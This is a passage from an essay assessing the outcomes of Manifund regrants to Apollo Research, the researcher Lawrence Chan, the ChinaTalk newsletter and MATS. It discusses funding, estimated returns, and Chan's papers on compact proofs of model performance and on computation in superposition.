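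In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It argued in *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC* (2026) that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the demand for its work. The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round, and Apollo named the investors but not the amount. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price based on an outside valuation, which partly protected what donors had paid for. One of its three directors, currently Daniel Kokotajlo, is allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations.

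This is close to what Abramovitch had hoped to avoid, although Apollo had said from the start that it might happen. The companies that Apollo tests also pay for the tests. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Those rules prevent the most obvious abuses, but Apollo, like any paid evaluator, still has an interest in being hired again.

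### What the regrant added

In 2025 Manifund described what it looks for in a regrant. The project should be at an early stage, need money quickly, and ideally be one that larger funders might miss. The regrantor should know something about it that others don't. Agreement between several regrantors also counts in its favour. Austin Chen added four warning signs: a grant of $100,000 or more, an established recipient with plenty of money, a single regrantor, and an extremely busy regrantor. He stressed that none of these makes a grant bad.

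Apollo does moderately well on these criteria. It was only a few months old, and Hubinger knew Hobbhahn's work firsthand, but that knowledge mattered less than it had for Timaeus because Apollo's reputation was already excellent. Chen commented that he had heard "almost universal praise" for Apollo and wondered whether regrantors should concentrate on smaller, newer projects. Three regrantors contributed, but two of them worked at the same company and decided together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent decisions would have been.

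Both Anthropic grants also reached Chen's $100,000 threshold, and the largest funder in the field already knew about Apollo. Manifund later called the Apollo grant "less exciting" than some others for this reason.

Manifund nonetheless estimated a tenfold return, based on its guess that Apollo's 2026 investment round raised about $20 million. It presumably divided that amount by the $2 million that Apollo had from its two main funders before the regrants. Counting the smaller donors and the regrants brings the 2023 total to about $2.5 million and the return down to eightfold. If the round raised only $10 million, the return would be fourfold.

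The estimate could also be too low, because investors in a startup measure their return by what the company is worth, not by how much it has just raised. If $20 million bought a fifth of Apollo, the remaining four fifths would be worth $80 million, or 32 times the 2023 total, without allowing for later donors. The method isn't much use if plausible guesses can give anything from four to 32. Like the 53-fold figure for Timaeus, it also measures fundraising rather than research. Apollo raised this money to develop products, starting with software that monitors AI coding agents, which was not in the 2023 proposal.

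Manifund's records show that Apollo withdrew about $310,000 in the first instalment, nearly all of it from Hubinger and Hume. Apollo put the full cost of a researcher at about $200,000 a year, so this was enough for roughly a year and a half of one person's work, with Hubinger's share covering six months.

Widespread enthusiasm for Apollo did not guarantee that someone else would have funded it. Chen recalled a "regrantor game of chicken", in which everyone thought that Apollo was obviously good but nobody knew whose budget should cover it. Several other donors also held back because they expected someone else to provide the money. Apollo later had difficulty making job offers, which suggests that it was short of funding.

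Apollo could have run for most of a year without the regrants, and Open Philanthropy later gave it another $2.2 million. Hubinger's grant most likely let Apollo hire one or two people some months sooner. Apollo would probably have tested o1 and worked with OpenAI on scheming without it.

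## The later grants to Lawrence Chan and ChinaTalk

Lawrence Chan left METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to do the equivalent of three months of independent research at about $10,000 a month. When he posted the project on Manifund in November 2023, he had been working on it for about three weeks and paying for it himself. He asked for $30,000 and hoped to recover his costs if the work went well.

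While working as a grantmaker, Chan had become convinced that too many AI safety researchers were working in the same few areas, mainly interpretability and testing language models. He wanted to encourage work in a neglected area. His first candidate was adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. Researchers had been very interested in it two years earlier but had since largely dropped it. He planned to read the literature, run small experiments and study a variant that disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its input.

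He set a clearer standard for failure than Timaeus had. He would consider the effort a failure if he did not produce at least two literature reviews, a blog post and a toy problem with preliminary results. This standard measured the quantity of his work but not its usefulness.

### Hubinger's view of independent research

Hubinger had encouraged Chan to post the proposal after someone he trusted recommended it. He cited Chan's record and the project ideas, which he found exciting. His main reservation was that alignment researchers without a mentor had mostly achieved little. He thought the grant might only keep Chan learning and working, though he counted that as a real benefit too. His budget was nearly spent, so he left part of the sum to other funders.

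Chan had the same worry about productivity. He had arranged for MATS staff to hold him to his plans, and he intended to find collaborators at FAR.AI and other research groups. He also had one good precedent from late 2022, when he extended Neel Nanda's work on grokking and got the results published. In grokking, a network suddenly learns to generalise long after it has memorised its training data.

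Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, commented that he trusted Chan's judgement and would have donated himself if he could have claimed British tax relief. Abramovitch had liked the proposal when he first saw it. He later returned to it, cited the endorsements from Nanda and Hubinger, and gave the remaining money. He weighed Nanda's opinion heavily because an earlier grant Nanda had endorsed, to the researcher Joseph Bloom, had gone very well. Becker decided not to fund the proposal, without looking at it closely, because he thought other regrantors probably would.

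Manifund's record of Chan's account shows donations of $25,000, $200 and $4,800, apparently in that order. The $25,000 most likely came from Hubinger and the $4,800 from Abramovitch. If so, Hubinger's endorsement brought in fairly little extra money.

The endorsements were also less independent than they look, because Nanda had worked with Chan and Abramovitch was partly following the other two. But Nanda had seen how Chan worked, so he knew more about him than most grantmakers know about an applicant.

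### A change of subject

Chan soon dropped adversarial training because it was no longer neglected. Stephen Casper and collaborators had published a paper on the variant that interested him, FAR.AI had finished a study of how adversarial training scales, and Anthropic and other companies were investing heavily in the area.

He moved to mechanistic interpretability even though he had described it as crowded. His reason was that most new work there improved sparse autoencoders, a form of the dictionary learning that Apollo used, or applied them to larger models, while far fewer people were working on the theory.

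Strictly speaking, Chan may have missed his own target. He had compiled one annotated bibliography before the grant, and his final report lists no further literature reviews. But it lists two research papers, which are much more valuable, so the project was not a failure.

### Proving that a model works

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging an explanation of a network by using it to prove a minimum for the network's accuracy. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high minimum with little computation.

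They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. The simplest proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible inputs and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but each extra number in the input multiplies the number of inputs by 64.

The team then worked out how the models find the answer. Each model has a single attention head, which assigns a weight to each number in the input. The weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one. If the input is 10, 15, 20 and 21, then 21 gets about 77% of the weight and 20 gets nearly all the rest. The head copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the model outputs 21.

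Knowing this shortens the proof because many inputs no longer need separate checks. In the input 5, 9, 30, 12, for example, if neither 5 nor 9 can cause an error separately, they can't cause one together, because the model's output is a weighted mixture. The proof can instead check simpler inputs such as 5, 5, 30, 12 and 9, 9, 30, 12, which keep the same largest and last numbers and contain at most one other number. There are fewer than 90,000 ways to choose those three numbers, and each leaves only a few cases.

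Still shorter proofs use the fact that a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size. They replace a large table of attention scores with a single list and a limit on the error. The proof has to assume that whatever the list leaves out does as much damage as possible, so the guarantee gets weaker:

| What the proof uses | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it checks every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
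| The model's overall structure | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The full explanation, without a trick for combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The trick in the last row addresses a common source of weakness in such proofs. Suppose one part of a model contributes y and another contributes −y, where y is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 and −10, for a total of −10, because it uses a different y for each part. Researchers can avoid this by moving the predictable part of the second contribution into the first before taking the worst cases, but they have to know which parts of the model vary with what.

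The team also found that, among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models whose attention scores fitted the simple list more closely. This is the best evidence that accurate explanations, and not just extra computation, strengthen the guarantee, though the relationship was fairly noisy.

The main obstacle is that small errors add up. A model's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. When the team simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. These models had only one layer, and a large network has far more steps where this can happen. The proofs also led to no major new insight into the models.

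In his final report, Chan wrote that he didn't expect formal proofs to scale to the most advanced models. He was more hopeful about heuristic arguments, an approach from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. Heuristic arguments don't provide certainty, and they rest on the assumption that the unexplained parts of a model behave typically rather than as badly as possible.

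Others have taken up the method mainly to evaluate explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for judging an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, whatever technique produced the explanation, and cites two follow-up studies, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. This use is more modest than proving powerful systems safe, but it addresses a problem in interpretability research, where there are few agreed ways to tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one.

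### Computing with overlapping features

Chan's other paper, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), was about superposition. Earlier models showed how a network could store overlapping features, but involved little computation with them. The paper studied the simple task of determining, for every pair among m on-or-off features, whether both are on. The obvious design needs one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

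Their design needs far fewer when m is large enough. Each neuron takes input from a small random set of features and fires if at least two of them are on. To find out whether features A and B are both on, one averages all the neurons that take input from both.

Sometimes a neuron fires when it shouldn't. Suppose features A and C are on but B is off. If 50 neurons take input from both A and B, and two of those also take input from C, those two fire. The average across the 50 is 2/50, or 0.04, which is close enough to zero. This works only if few features are on at once, because otherwise too many neurons fire wrongly.

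The number of pairs grows with m², but the number of neurons in a single layer grows only roughly with the square root of m, even when the input features already overlap. Small errors would build up over many layers, so the team added error-correcting layers between the computing ones. The required width of these deeper networks grows roughly with m^(2/3).

"Roughly" leaves out a large factor here. Even in the simplest case, where the input features don't overlap, the proof uses a width proportional to (log m)⁸. For 1,000 features, that factor is about five million, ten times the number of neurons in the obvious design. A real network might need far fewer, but the theorem describes how the required number of neurons grows and gives little information about networks of any particular size.

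A wide enough network also represents all the pairs before any training, when its weights are still random. Researchers can therefore find a feature in a network's activity that the network never uses. That is a good reason for caution about probes like those Apollo tested for detecting deception, and about the features that sparse autoencoders find.

The paper treats a network as a sparse boolean circuit, a series of simple logical steps in which only a few features are on at a time. Hänni and colleagues acknowledged that this view "could turn out to be thoroughly confused". In his final report, Chan wrote that he had become convinced it was incorrect, because every interesting kind of computation seemed to need features that inhibit or compete with one another, which these circuits don't allow. He thought the natural next step was a model of superposition that included inhibition. The theorems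 still hold, but Chan's objection makes it doubtful how much they explain about real networks.

### How much the grant to Chan achieved

Chan spent the $30,000 on his salary and taxes, while FAR.AI and Constellation, a research centre, provided computing power. Jason Gross led the proofs project. He and his colleagues say the Alignment Research Center funded it and made it possible. Chan led the writing, turned informal claims into theorems and developed a measure of how much of a model an explanation leaves unexplained. Three other researchers, including Jake Mendel of Apollo Research, shared the main credit for the superposition paper.

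Both papers would probably have appeared without the grant, since Chan was already working at his own expense and his co-authors had other support. The regrant was still a decent use of $30,000, because it most likely gave him more time for the work and improved the papers, especially the one on proofs, for which he wrote the core text.

The result is little evidence for or against Hubinger's doubts, because Chan ended up doing little work alone. His successful projects were collaborations with experienced researchers, which is consistent with Hubinger's view that unmentored, solitary research tends to go badly.

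When the grant ended, Chan was choosing between METR, his unfinished doctorate and other jobs. He wrote that he was "pretty confused" about his career and asked for advice.

### ChinaTalk

Hubinger's support for ChinaTalk had much less to do with his own expertise. Its founder, Jordan Schneider, was running the newsletter and podcast part-time on about $35,000 a year and supporting himself mainly by consulting. ChinaTalk had 26,000 subscribers, and in its 2023 proposal it asked for $150,000 so that Schneider could work on it full-time and hire a fellow for a year to cover China and AI safety.

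The case for the grant was that the United States and China would produce nearly all the most advanced AI, while few people in America studied China professionally. Schneider put the number at no more than 700. Becker added that military competition could push governments to give AI control of critical systems, so it would help to know what China was likely to do.

Becker, a long-time listener, was suspicious at first because he couldn't see why the best English-language coverage of China he knew of had so little money. He wondered whether other funders knew something he didn't. After speaking to Schneider, he consulted two people he trusted, one of them a China expert who had once doubted Schneider's technical knowledge, and both were enthusiastic.

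He concluded that other funders' reasons for not supporting ChinaTalk had nothing to do with its quality. Philanthropists lacked expertise on China and feared the politics, and some advertisers had similar worries. Funders in the effective altruism movement, which supports much of AI safety, were wary of anything that resembled an AI race. Schneider had also only just begun to raise money, because he had hoped to live on subscriptions. One grantmaker, Luke Muehlhauser, liked ChinaTalk but was too busy to consider such a small grant.

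This explanation is persuasive because Becker looked for evidence against the grant before making it. He called it perhaps the best opportunity on Manifund at the time and wanted regrantors to give at least $50,000. When he later gave more, he said he was less optimistic but still broadly agreed with his original case.

Hubinger does not appear to have published a reason for his share of the grant. It doesn't fit well with his other choices, since it supported journalism and policy analysis and he had no obvious advantage in judging either. He may have relied on Becker's research, which would have been sensible, but in that case Becker deserves most of the credit for finding ChinaTalk. Manifund now lists the early grants to ChinaTalk among Becker's successes.

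The regrants slightly exceeded ChinaTalk's previous annual budget. They were its first outside funding, and Manifund reports that they let Schneider spend less time consulting. They were far too little to also pay for the fellow, whose position alone would have cost $85,000.

By spring 2025 ChinaTalk had 51,000 subscribers and a team of six, according to Manifund's review. The subscriber growth is weak evidence that the grant helped, because ChinaTalk had reported audience growth of 140% in the year before it applied, and at that rate it would have passed 60,000 within another year.

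ChinaTalk's coverage of DeepSeek is better evidence that its work was useful. It published an English translation of an interview with Liang Wenfeng, the Chinese AI company's chief executive, and was following the company before its models surprised most Western observers in January 2025. Richardson wrote that, as a trader, he might have made a lot of money by paying attention. It is harder to show that the coverage made AI safer, or that Schneider would have missed the story without the regrants.

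In 2026 ChinaTalk has five full-time staff and funding from Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic and Coefficient Giving. The regrants helped support ChinaTalk before large funders did, when it was good but hard to fund. ChinaTalk now describes its subject as technology, China, US policy and war, which is much broader than the AI safety project in the proposal.

### The grant to MATS

Hubinger doesn't seem to have published a reason for his small grant to MATS either. Hume explained his on MATS's project page, where he wrote that the programme had impressed him and gave Hobbhahn's path from MATS to Apollo as an example.

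The additional places cost less than MATS's estimate of about $35,000 per scholar, so the donations paid for roughly 50% more scholars than expected. But a cohort already had about 60 scholars, so Hubinger's share made very little difference to its size.
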